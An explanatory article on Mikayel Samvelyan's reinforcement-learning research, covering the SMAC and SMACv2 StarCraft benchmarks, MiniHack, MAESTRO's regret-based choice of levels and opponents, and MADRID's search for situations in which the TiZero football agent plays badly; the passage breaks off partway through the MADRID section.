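# Mikayel Samvelyan's research, from StarCraft benchmarks to automated searches for the weaknesses of AI systems

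## Samvelyan's career and his two benchmarks, SMAC and MiniHack

Mikayel Samvelyan is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies robustness, or how well a trained system handles situations that differ from those in its training. His main projects date from 2019 to 2024. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and MiniHack are benchmarks, sets of standard tasks on which researchers compare learning methods. MAESTRO is a method for training agents. MADRID and Rainbow Teaming are methods for finding weaknesses in systems that are already trained. MADRID was used on a simulated football team, and Rainbow Teaming on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

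Samvelyan took a bachelor's and a master's degree in informatics and applied mathematics at Yerevan State University in Armenia, then a master's in computer science at Oxford, according to Meta AI's staff profile *Mikayel Samvelyan*. He also held engineering jobs at Reddit and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, among other places. His early research came out of a collaboration with Shimon Whiteson at Oxford, the last-named author on the papers that introduced SMAC and its successor. The 2019 SMAC paper had ten authors, eight of them at Oxford. Samvelyan, who shared first authorship with Tabish Rashid, gave his affiliation as the Russian-Armenian University.

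He then did a doctorate jointly at University College London (UCL) and Meta's research laboratory, supervised by Tim Rocktäschel of UCL. The profile *Mikayel Samvelyan* by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, dates the doctorate from September 2020 to September 2024 and gives his affiliation as Google DeepMind. His thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), brings together MiniHack and MAESTRO, which he led, and MADRID and Rainbow Teaming, which he co-led; SMAC came earlier.

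### Agents, policies and levels

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number as its reward. Nobody shows it the right action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return:

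R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent seeks immediate reward when γ is near 0, but will accept a loss now for a gain much later when γ is near 1.

A level is one version of an environment, such as a maze with its walls in particular places. A human can design the levels, or an algorithm can place the walls afresh each time, which is called procedural generation. The difference matters because agents overfit. An agent that always trains in the same maze may memorise a route and fail when a wall moves. Co-players, the other agents in the environment, also add variety, whether they are teammates or opponents. They are harder to prepare for than walls because they respond to what the agent does.

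### SMAC

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, raise armies and fight. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC), by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), uses only the fighting. They complained that researchers on cooperative learning mostly tested their algorithms on toy problems of their own making, so nobody could compare results. SMAC is a shared set of 14 fixed battles. A separate agent controls each unit of one army, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy with hand-written rules.

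An agent receives information only about a circle around its own unit, with a radius of nine on the game's scale. For each unit inside the circle, it gets the distance, relative position, type, health and shield. It can shoot only as far as six, so it has to move into range before it fires. Teammates disappear from its observations when they die or leave the circle, so an agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one.

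These limits apply when the team fights, but during training the learning algorithm may use the full state of the battle, including the position of every unit. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. They use it because an engineer can train a team of robots in a simulator that holds all the information, but the robots must then work with limited sensors and perhaps no way to communicate.

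All the agents on a team receive the same reward, which consists of points for damage dealt, 10 for each kill and 200 for a win, scaled down so that a perfect battle earns about 20. A shared reward makes it hard to work out whose action earned it. QMIX, an algorithm that Rashid, Samvelyan and four others published in 2018, handles this by splitting one team value into individual ones. Each agent a has a network that estimates Qₐ, the value of each action open to it, from its own history. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot, an estimate of the whole team's future reward. The mixing weights depend on the full state of the battle, but QMIX passes them through an absolute-value function so that none can be negative. It follows that, for every agent,

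∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0

QMIX is constrained so that a higher Qₐ for one agent never means a lower Q_tot for the team. Each agent can therefore pick the action with its own highest Qₐ, and the joint choice will also have the highest Q_tot. This means the agents no longer need the mixing network after training. The same constraint prevents QMIX from properly representing cases where an agent's better action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

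To measure progress, Samvelyan and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps, switched off random exploration and ran 32 test episodes. They repeated each experiment in five independent runs and reported the median win rate, which keeps one freak run from distorting the result. The scores for QMIX spread across almost the whole scale:

- It won 99% of the time on 2s3z, where two Stalkers and three Zealots meet an identical army.
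- On MMM2, where ten units face twelve, it won 69%. Three rival learning methods won 1% or nothing.
- On corridor it won 1%. Six Zealots there face 24 Zerglings and have to block a narrow passage together, or the swarm surrounds them.

The researchers also ran a crude script that has the whole team attack the nearest enemy until it dies, then the next one. The script won 90% of its games on 2s3z and none on MMM2 or corridor. The 99% is therefore weak evidence of learned coordination, while the 69% is much better.

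### What the battles failed to test

By 2022 other groups were reporting near-perfect win rates on most of the 14 battles, which was reason enough to build something harder. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), including Samvelyan and Whiteson, also found a more basic fault in SMAC. Each battle starts with the same units in the same places. If an environment always begins the same way, and the same actions always have the same effects, a team can play optimally by repeating a fixed sequence of actions, without observing the battle.

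They tested how close SMAC came to this. They trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's own ID, with no information about friends or enemies, and compared them with policies that had the usual observations. For training they used MAPPO, another leading algorithm for teams, and then tried QMIX on the maps that the blind MAPPO policies had not completely solved. (Both algorithms could still use the full state during training, as is normal in SMAC.)

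The blind MAPPO policies did as well as the sighted ones on four maps, including 2s3z. They did clearly worse than the sighted ones on 27m_vs_30m, where 27 Marines face 30, but still won often. Blind QMIX policies did well on MMM2. There were only four maps on which both algorithms' blind policies failed: corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m.

The split does not match the maps' difficulty ratings. In 2019, Samvelyan and his colleagues had rated MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m "super hard", alongside corridor, yet a team could do well on both without observing the game. They were hard because a good sequence of moves was difficult to find. Finding one is a real achievement for a learning algorithm, and blind policies still did significantly worse than sighted ones over the suite as a whole. But a high score on most SMAC maps did not show that a team could adjust to what it observed.

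A second experiment supports this reading. Ellis and colleagues took trained QMIX teams and fitted a model to predict Q_tot, the team's estimate of how well it is doing, from the time step alone. The model came within 10% on all but two of the battles they examined, which suggests that the estimates depended very little on what was happening in the battle.

SMAC's limits on what each agent can see also mattered less than its designers intended. Hidden information makes a task truly decentralised only if one agent sees something relevant to another's choices that the other neither knows nor can infer. In SMAC, each agent sees so far that teammates mostly see the same things.

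SMACv2 uses procedural generation to stop agents from relying on memorised sequences. Every episode has new team compositions and starting positions, so agents are tested on battles they have never seen. Blind policies fail to learn under these conditions. The researchers also varied the sight and attack ranges and added an optional challenge in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it when in range. Teammates that don't see the enemy have to infer its presence from how that agent behaves.

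Recent scores suggest that the change worked. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several methods on five of the old maps and on one SMACv2 task, in which two teams of five Protoss units fight each other. The table compares its win rates for QMIX and MAPPO with the 2019 figures for QMIX.

| Battle | QMIX, 2019 (%) | QMIX, 2026 (%) | MAPPO, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 97 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
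| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 78.5 | 90.5 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 74.2 | 81.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 3 | 58.6 | 71.2 |
| corridor | 1 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| SMACv2, Protoss 5 v 5 | – | 36.8 | 47.5 |

The best method in the comparison was their own, which adds a reward for actions that help teammates several steps later. It won between 83% and 98% of battles on the old maps and 66.5% on the SMACv2 task. These results come from one group's runs and include only one SMACv2 task, so they are limited evidence, but the QMIX figure has some independent support. *MASTARS* (2026), a study of how to enlarge datasets of recorded play, used QMIX to collect battles on SMACv2 and got win rates of about 40% for both Protoss and Terran teams of five. Four years after it appeared, SMACv2 still leaves much more room for improvement than the old maps.

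### MiniHack

SMACv2 varies the armies and where they start, but every level is still a StarCraft battle. MiniHack, which Samvelyan had led at Meta a year earlier, lets researchers choose what kind of problem the levels pose. It is built on NetHack, an old dungeon game with very simple graphics and very complicated rules, in which players descend through more than 50 procedurally generated floors, fetch a special object and climb out again. People often need years to win it once. When an agent dies in the full game, researchers can't tell whether poor exploration, memory or planning was to blame. Simple grid worlds isolate these abilities well but have few objects and rules.

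Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *MiniHack the Planet*, found a middle ground between the two by using a small language that NetHack's developers had made for describing dungeon floors. A description can specify every square of a map or leave parts to chance. The command `MONSTER:random,random` places a random monster at a random location, and `MAZEWALK` carves a new maze each time. One short example picks lava, water or ice at random, draws two rivers of it across a ten-by-ten grid, adds two random monsters, turns 5% of the floor into trees and adds a staircase. Each run produces a different level. NetHack provides more than 580 types of monster, about 450 items, and rules for how they all affect one another.

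Researchers who prefer Python can build the same things with a few function calls and then choose which events earn a reward. In one such task, an apple lies at the centre of a labyrinth, with a Minotaur that can kill the agent up close. The agent has to find a wand of death somewhere in the passages, zap the Minotaur from a distance and eat the apple.

MiniHack also came with a ready-made suite of tasks. Its 44 navigation tasks need little more than movement. Its skill tasks offer 75 actions, many of which work only as part of a sequence. To put on a ring, for example, an agent has to select the command, then the ring, then the hand.

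Because a small edit makes a task harder, researchers can find the point at which a method fails. In KeyRoom, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the staircase behind it. Samvelyan and colleagues tried three baselines: IMPALA, a standard learning algorithm, and two methods that give the agent a bonus for exploring. All three solved the small random version, KeyRoom-Random-S5, but none solved the large one, KeyRoom-Random-S15. In the skill tasks, agents likewise learned to zap a wand of death at a monster in the simplest setting but made no progress on the medium one.

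Agents may have failed in the larger KeyRoom because they never earned a reward to learn from. Early in training, an agent acts almost at random, and a larger room makes it far less likely to find the key, the door and the staircase in the right order. Without a reward, it learns nothing that could generalise. The researchers took the result as a failure to generalise at scale, but they had trained and tested on the same full range of levels, with none held back for the test. To test generalisation, they recommended training on a limited set of levels and testing on others.

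### Language models in the dungeon

Unlike those baselines, language models have been trained on text about NetHack, but at first this helped them little in MiniHack. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six game environments, gave models a written description of the scene and a map in text characters, and prompted them for one action at a time. It used five kinds of MiniHack task and scored each episode 100 for success and 0 otherwise. None of the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved the quest tasks or the box-pushing puzzles. In the full game of NetHack, models would die from eating rotten food even though they could explain, when asked, that it was dangerous.

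Newer results are better, but they depend heavily on what the model has to do for itself. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on seven MiniHack tasks, with 32 episodes each. When it used basic commands, each equivalent to one keystroke, GPT-5 succeeded in 28% of episodes on a hard wand-of-death task and in none on Quest-Hard, which combines navigation, item use and combat. When it could call ready-made code for jobs such as exploring or fighting at close range, its success rate rose to 97% on the wand task and 25% on Quest-Hard. The average gain across all seven tasks was 55 percentage points.

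GPT-5 achieved the 97% with a code library that Cupiał and colleagues supplied. The library handles step-by-step movement, at which the unaided model was weak, while the model chooses what to do next. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do in MiniHack.

### The case for endless challenges

In his thesis, Samvelyan argues that agents trained on a fixed set of human-designed tasks eventually hit a "learning wall", where their performance levels off and they stop learning because nothing in their environment is new. His examples include Atari games, the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and SMAC, where QMIX or MAPPO can train a team to fight well but further training then brings no improvement. The real world keeps producing situations that no designer could have listed in advance, so an agent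 that has stopped learning will eventually meet something it cannot handle. His remedy is open-endedness, by which he means systems that keep generating challenges that are both new and learnable.

Researchers can keep learning from a fixed task for years after a given agent has reached the limit he describes and has nothing left to learn from it. The corridor map did not change between 2019 and 2026, yet QMIX's win rate on it rose from 1% to nearly 50% as researchers learned to train it better.

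Procedural generation alone isn't enough to keep an agent improving. SMACv2 and MiniHack can generate endless levels, but they draw them from a range that a person specified, without regard to what the agent can already do. In KeyRoom, for example, an agent that has mastered the small rooms gains little from another small room, while one that starts in the large rooms may never earn a reward. The hard part of Samvelyan's proposal is making the levels "learnable", which requires selecting the ones that this agent could learn from now. The MiniHack team first tried this in a five-by-five room, using an algorithm that placed obstacles to suit the learner. MAESTRO extends the idea to levels that contain an opponent.

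## MAESTRO: training an agent against levels and opponents chosen together

To choose levels that suit a learner, an algorithm needs a measure of how much the learner could still gain from each one. MAESTRO uses regret, which is how much worse an agent does on a level than the best possible policy would. If V(π, θ) is the return that policy π can expect on level θ, and π* is the best policy for that level, then

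Regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. If a perfect player would always escape, an agent that escapes 95% of the time has a regret of 0.05, and one that escapes 20% of the time has a regret of 0.8. If a wall seals off the exit, the regret is 0 because even the best policy would fail. Choosing levels with high regret therefore favors levels that are hard but solvable, whereas choosing levels with low scores would keep selecting sealed mazes.

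In his thesis, Samvelyan also defends regret as a goal for the agent. An agent that maximises its average return may do very well on most levels but fail disastrously on a few. He prefers minimax regret, which makes the agent's largest regret on any level as small as possible, though this may lower its average return.

### PAIRED in a five-by-five room

In unsupervised environment design, a "teacher" algorithm adapts the levels to a "student" agent as it learns. Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020, along with an algorithm called PAIRED. In PAIRED, an adversary builds levels for the student, called the protagonist. Since nobody knows the best policy for a new level, PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, to stand in for it. Both agents play each level, and the adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The adversary gains nothing from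 a level that both agents solve or both fail, so it learns to build levels that only the antagonist can solve.

The MiniHack team tried the PAIRED algorithm in a five-by-five room, where its adversary could place walls, lava, a monster and a locked door. The protagonist trained only in these small rooms, yet it got better at larger, unseen tasks. One was MultiRoom-N2-Extreme, which has two rooms with monsters, locked doors and lava in place of walls. The team's standard learning methods made no progress on that task even when trained on it directly. This was a small demonstration, with five runs, but it suggests that an agent can learn more from well-chosen easy levels than from the hard task itself.

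An adversary of this kind is difficult to train because it gets no reward until it has placed every object. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that it also tends to produce levels that are too alike. Prioritised level replay (PLR) usually works better and has no adversary to train. It generates levels at random, estimates the student's regret on each, stores the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer and trains the student on them again.

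### Why the level and the opponent belong together

Training an agent for a competitive game also requires choosing its opponents. The simplest method is self-play, in which the agent always plays its current self. This keeps the games evenly matched, but the agent may cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat its earlier selves as it learns to beat the present one. Fictitious self-play prevents this by drawing opponents evenly from all past versions, but it wastes many games on weak ones. Prioritised fictitious self-play favours strong opponents, choosing each in proportion to (1 − w)ᵖ, where w is the probability that the agent beats it. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one that it beats nine times in ten.

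None of these methods accounts for where the game takes place. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues argued in *MAESTRO* (2023) that an open field may be most dangerous when the opponent attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be harder when the opponent is defensive. They illustrated this with an invented game that has four levels and three opponents. Each entry below is the student's regret for one pairing of level and opponent.

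| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chooses the level and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, takes level 3 and opponent C, a pair with a regret of 0.4. A teacher that looks at all twelve pairs finds level 1 with opponent A, where the regret is 0.6. The averages hide this pair because level 1 is hard only when A is in it. No level has a lower average than level 1, and no opponent has a lower average than A.

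The same thing happened in real training. Samvelyan and his colleagues took 16 random levels from each of two games and estimated a trained student's regret on each level against every opponent it had trained with. In both games, the level and the opponent that each had the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret.

### How MAESTRO chooses

MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents, all of them frozen copies of the student from earlier in training. Each opponent has its own buffer, which holds up to 1,000 levels on which the student had high regret against that opponent. Training then repeats the following steps:

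1. MAESTRO finds the highest regret score in each buffer. The opponent with the highest score of all gets 90% of the probability of playing next, and the other 10% is split evenly across the whole population, so the student keeps meeting every opponent.
2. With equal probability, MAESTRO either replays an old level or generates a new one.
3. For a replay, it draws a level from the chosen opponent's buffer, favouring those with high regret and those it has not used for a while. The student plays the level and updates its policy.
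4. If the level is new, the student plays it only so that MAESTRO can estimate its regret. The level goes into that opponent's buffer if the score is high enough, but the student's policy does not change.
5. After many episodes, a frozen copy of the student joins the population with an empty buffer.

Because the first step uses each buffer's maximum rather than its average, MAESTRO can find a pair like level 1 and opponent A. Freezing the opponents matters because a stored score would soon be wrong if the opponent kept improving. Scores still go out of date as the student changes, which is a reason to revisit old levels. The student learns only from replays, so half the games are used only for scouting, but it trains only on levels the teacher has selected.

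MAESTRO's buffers keep the levels with the highest regret, even if those levels are all alike. Any variety comes from the random level generator and the mix of opponents. MAESTRO does not use quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen features.

### Estimating regret

The fourth step requires an estimate of regret, and MAESTRO has no antagonist to compare the student with. It uses the student's own results. As the student learns, it also trains a value function V(s), which predicts its return from situation s onwards. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares these predictions with R_max, the best return the student has ever had on that level:

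MaxMC = average over steps t of [R_max − V(sₜ)]

Positive value loss (PVL) instead looks for moments when the student did better than it predicted. The prediction error at step t is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward and γ the discount factor. PVL adds up the errors from each step onwards, giving later ones less weight, and replaces any negative total with zero:

PVL = average over steps t of max(0, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …)

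The constant λ, between 0 and 1, helps set how quickly the weights shrink.

Both formulas use the student's own performance in place of the best possible policy's. For example, if the student has never won on a level, R_max stays low, and MaxMC cannot show that a better player would have won. Samvelyan acknowledges in his thesis that misestimated regret is a fundamental problem and can steer training towards the wrong levels.

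### What the theorem guarantees

Dennis also contributed the theory behind MAESTRO. His theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It describes the student's strategy if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the student nor the teacher can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The student then plays a Bayesian Nash equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent knows which level they are on and the student has only its usual observations. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player does as well as it can given what it knows, so the student is prepared for opponents who have already specialised in the level. The result is stronger if both players can see everything, because the student then plays a Nash equilibrium strategy on every level that the teacher uses.

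Nobody has proved that MAESTRO's training reaches an equilibrium, and Samvelyan and his colleagues left this as an open question. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods such as PAIRED are unlikely to reach one, because they train neural networks on both sides, and such training isn't guaranteed to converge. Their own method provably converges to a locally optimal policy. Its adversary only adjusts the probabilities of levels in a fixed set, and gets a bonus for spreading probability across them. But the proof covers a single agent with no opponent, and they dropped some of its assumptions in their experiments because the agents did better without them.

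MAESTRO's experiments only partly meet the theorem's conditions. Players have a limited view in both test games, so the stronger result does not apply. One of the games, car racing, is also not zero-sum. On a track of n tiles, a car earns 1000/n for reaching a tile first and 500/n for reaching it second, so both cars can score well. The evidence for MAESTRO is therefore mainly its agents' performance.

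### Tournaments on unseen levels

The other test game was LaserTag, in which two players try to tag each other in a grid with walls. Each sees only a 5 × 5 area in front of it. The first to tag the other gets a reward of 1, the loser gets −1, and the game ends. The training levels were random grids between 5 × 5 and 15 × 15, with walls on up to half the squares. In car racing, the training tracks were random closed curves.

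Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six baselines, each combining one of two ways of choosing levels (at random or by PLR) with one of the three kinds of self-play. They trained ten agents per method for LaserTag and five for car racing, each from a different random seed. Agents from different methods then competed in a tournament on 13 human-designed LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks, none of which they had seen in training. The LaserTag tournament included 6,500 games for each pair of methods.

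MAESTRO had the highest average return in both tournaments. The self-play agents led early in LaserTag because they updated their policies more often, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In car racing, MAESTRO beat every baseline and spent less time on the grass. The researchers also tried two versions of MAESTRO, one that chose opponents at random and one that chose them by win rate. Both learned more slowly and ended up less robust, which is good evidence that choosing opponents by estimated regret helps.

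Another test matched MAESTRO's agents against specialists, which had trained for the same number of updates but only on the level where the match took place. MAESTRO's agents had never seen these levels, yet they beat the specialists on average across four LaserTag levels and three Formula 1 tracks. The sample is small, but the result makes sense in a competitive game, because a specialist that knows the level can still lose to an opponent whose style is new to it.

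MAESTRO also appeared to adapt its levels to the opponents. In LaserTag, the walls became denser throughout training. The grids grew at first, as the student learned to find its way around, then shrank once stronger opponents had joined the population. In a small, dense maze, the student has to navigate and fight at the same time. PLR also moved towards denser walls but did not shrink the grids as much.

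MAESTRO is limited to two competing players. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) extends MAESTRO's idea of choosing levels and co-players together to agents that have to cooperate with people they have not met before.

### Do the estimates measure regret?

A year after MAESTRO appeared, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two estimates in *No Regrets* and found that both performed poorly. They took an agent trained on a robot navigation task with PLR and MaxMC and ran it on 2,500 levels chosen to cover the full range of success rates evenly. A good score should have picked out the levels that the agent solved sometimes but not always. MaxMC did not, and instead rose slightly with the success rate. PVL did a little better, but was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The researchers suspect that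 the value function is the cause, because an agent that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return accurately.

They proposed ranking levels by "learnability" instead. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. To compare methods, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and measured each agent on the ones where it did worst. Agents trained by learnability were more robust than those trained with PLR, and so were agents trained on something close to true regret, which the researchers could calculate by using only levels they knew to be solvable. This suggests that regret is a good way to choose levels, but that the estimates of it are poor.

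MAESTRO relied on both estimates, in games where agents see only part of the level. Rutherford and colleagues did not test MAESTRO, and their findings do not change its tournament wins, but they weaken the explanation for them. For instance, the evidence that choosing levels and opponents jointly finds higher-regret pairs is based on estimated regret, so it may partly reflect errors in the student's predictions.

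Some researchers have since switched to learnability, as in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026). But learnability has a flaw too, which *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A level that the agent has never solved scores zero, even if it is solvable. The original formula also works only for tasks with two outcomes, success and failure. Monette and colleagues extended it to other tasks by using the variance of the agent's returns.

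Others have kept regret and tried to estimate it better. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term to PVL for errors in predicting what will happen next in the environment. Mead and colleagues object that PVL gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than expected, whereas on a hard level it is more likely to do worse. They take the most promising point the agent reached, according to its own value function, and measure how far the outcome fell short of it. A large drop suggests that the agent threw away a good position. Agents trained with this estimate did better than those trained with MaxMC or PVL, notably in mazes where a few levels require a key. However, an overoptimistic value function can give an impossible level a high score, so the researchers set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. As with learnability, this also excludes levels that the agent could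 learn to solve but hasn't yet.

Even exact regret can mislead the teacher when the student cannot see everything. Suppose the best policy for a level earns 1, but the student's limited view keeps it from earning more than 0.7. Its regret will never fall below 0.3, so the teacher may keep choosing that level after the student has learned all it can from it.

MADRID, Samvelyan's next project, looks for weaknesses in an agent that has already been trained. It measures regret against weaker reference policies that play the same level, and does not use a value function.

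## MADRID: mapping the mistakes of a trained football team

MADRID (Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity) uses quality-diversity search to find many different kinds of situations in which a trained agent does badly. Searching only for the level on which the agent does worst tends to return the same failure repeatedly, since small changes to one bad situation usually produce another.

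### MAP-Elites

MADRID is built on MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a score and a few features, and divides the features into a grid of cells, called the archive. In one of their examples, the score is a robot design's speed and the features are its height and weight. The algorithm looks for the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest tall, light robot, and so on.

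It begins with some random solutions, puts each in the cell that matches its features, and keeps only the best in each cell. It then repeats four steps:

1. Sample a solution at random from the filled cells and copy it.
2. Mutate the copy by making a small random change.
3. Score the new solution and measure its features, which determine its cell.
4. Store it if that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score. Otherwise, discard it.

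As an invented example, suppose the solutions are starting positions in a football match, the features are where the ball is, and the score is how badly a team plays from that position. After the random start, the archive holds these scores:

| | Own third | Midfield | Opponent's third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.25 | empty | 0.5 |
| Centre | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The algorithm copies the position in central midfield and shifts everyone slightly, which moves the ball out to the wing. The new position scores 0, but the algorithm keeps it because the midfield wing cell is empty. Next, it copies a position from the opponent's wing, and the ball moves into the centre. This copy scores 0.75, but the position already in that cell scores 1, so the algorithm discards the copy even though it beats everything else in the grid. Finally, it copies the new midfield position that scored 0. The ball moves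 back into the team's own third and the copy scores 0.5, so it replaces the position there, which scored 0.25.

The last step shows why keeping poor solutions helps. A position that is useless in its own cell can be one small change away from a good one in another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did.

Standard MAP-Elites always draws its random changes from the same distribution. For MADRID, Samvelyan and his colleagues used a variant called CMA-ME, which Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*. CMA-ME runs several small searches at once, each of which samples more in the directions of change that have given the best results. The version that MADRID uses ranks filling an empty cell above improving a filled one, and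 larger improvements above smaller ones. A search that stops improving the archive restarts from a random stored solution. In the card game Hearthstone, CMA-ME found strategies that won 15% more games than those from MAP-Elites.

Samvelyan also co-wrote *Mix-ME* (Ingvarsson et al., 2023), which uses MAP-Elites to build teams. It stores a whole team of agents in each cell and makes new teams by taking the first agent from one stored team, the second from another, and so on. The paper compares this to a coach who picks a goalkeeper from one club and a striker from another. The teams controlled simulated robots, with a separate agent for each leg or joint, and the features were how long each foot spent on the ground. Mixing worked better than only mutating one team at a time on the three robots with more than two agents, but worse on Walker2d, which has two.

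### TiZero

Samvelyan and his colleagues chose TiZero as MADRID's target because it was strong, and finding mistakes in a weak agent proves little. TiZero plays 11-a-side matches in Google Research Football, an open-source 3D simulation (Kurach et al., 2019). Ten agents control the outfield players, each choosing from 19 actions such as passing, shooting and sprinting. A simple script controls the goalkeeper.

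Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained TiZero for 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics chips. It started against weak opponents, with the ball near their goal, and moved through ten levels of difficulty to the full game. It then played against a growing pool of its earlier versions. In the final evaluation, TiZero won 85% of its matches against a range of earlier systems and lost 6.5%. The simulation's built-in hard scripted bot won 15.6% in the same comparison.

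### How MADRID scores a position

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) defined a level as the starting positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball, or 42 numbers, since each position has two coordinates. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match.

True regret is measured against the best possible policy, which nobody has, so MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference policies instead. These are 48 checkpoints (copies of TiZero saved during its training) and the simulation's easy, medium and hard scripted bots. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and repeats this grid for each reference policy, making 8,160 cells.

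The score for a level is

Estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first side named scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if there is no goal. A reference policy plays one side against TiZero, then TiZero plays both sides from the same position. The simulation involves chance, so the researchers averaged the score over four runs.

Suppose the reference policy scores in all four runs, for an average of 1. When TiZero plays in its place, it concedes in three runs and the fourth ends without a goal, for an average of −0.75. The estimated regret is 1 − (−0.75) = 1.75, close to the maximum of 2. If TiZero had also scored every time, the estimate would have been 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting TiZero's result keeps a level from getting a high score just because one side starts with an open goal.

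Different mistakes can produce a high score. TiZero may have defended badly against the reference policy, or it may have wasted an attack from which the reference policy scored. The researchers had to watch the matches to find out which.

MADRID then follows the steps of MAP-Elites. It samples a level along with its reference policy, moves the players and ball by small random amounts, estimates the regret, and finds the cell for the new ball position and the same reference policy. If the cell is empty or its level has lower regret, MADRID stores the new level there. The pseudocode in Samvelyan's thesis mistakenly stores b′, the description of the level's features, instead of θ′, the level itself. An archive of descriptions would contain only ball positions, with no players to move in the next round.

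### What the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two baselines, using three random seeds for each. The random baseline generated new levels and kept no archive. The targeted baseline kept the best levels in an archive, but generated every new level from scratch instead of altering a stored one. Each MADRID run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days.

The average estimated regret on the random baseline's levels was slightly below zero, so TiZero was the stronger side from a typical random position. The targeted baseline kept up with MADRID at first, then fell behind. MADRID ended with the highest average regret. It found high-regret levels all over the pitch, and regret was somewhat higher where the reference policy started near TiZero's goal.

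In about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining games had no goals. The 90% figure can be higher because a reference policy also does better if it avoids conceding a goal that TiZero would have let in. Later checkpoints produced higher regret than earlier ones, and the scripted bots produced about as much as checkpoints from the middle of training.

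These percentages come from levels that the search selected because they were bad for TiZero, so they don't measure how often it makes mistakes in normal play. They are compatible with its 85% win rate in full matches.

The researchers watched the highest-scoring levels and described 11 kinds of failure. Three stand out:

- **Offside passes.** TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. From the same positions, the reference policies kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored.
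- **Own goals.** TiZero's players sometimes shot into their own net from positions where the reference policies counterattacked.
- **Slow dribblers.** TiZero's players always sprint, and they defend mainly by blocking an opponent's path instead of tackling. In one level, an opponent walked past three of them and scored.

Samvelyan and colleagues concluded from the offside passes that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. Lin and colleagues had included offside flags among TiZero's inputs, but it had evidently not learned to use them reliably in these positions.

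Most of the other failures were in attack. TiZero shot from narrow angles, hesitated in front of goal, or shot while sprinting and missed. It also tended not to pass to better-placed teammates, whereas all three scripted bots did so consistently. This is surprising, because Lin and colleagues had rewarded successful passes before a goal, and TiZero averaged 19 passes a match, well above the 11.5 of the next-best system. A match average doesn't show whether a team passes at the right moment, so standard statistics would miss this weakness.

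### Lucky scores

MADRID keeps the highest score in each cell, and each score comes from only four runs, so some levels are probably in the archive because TiZero was unlucky.

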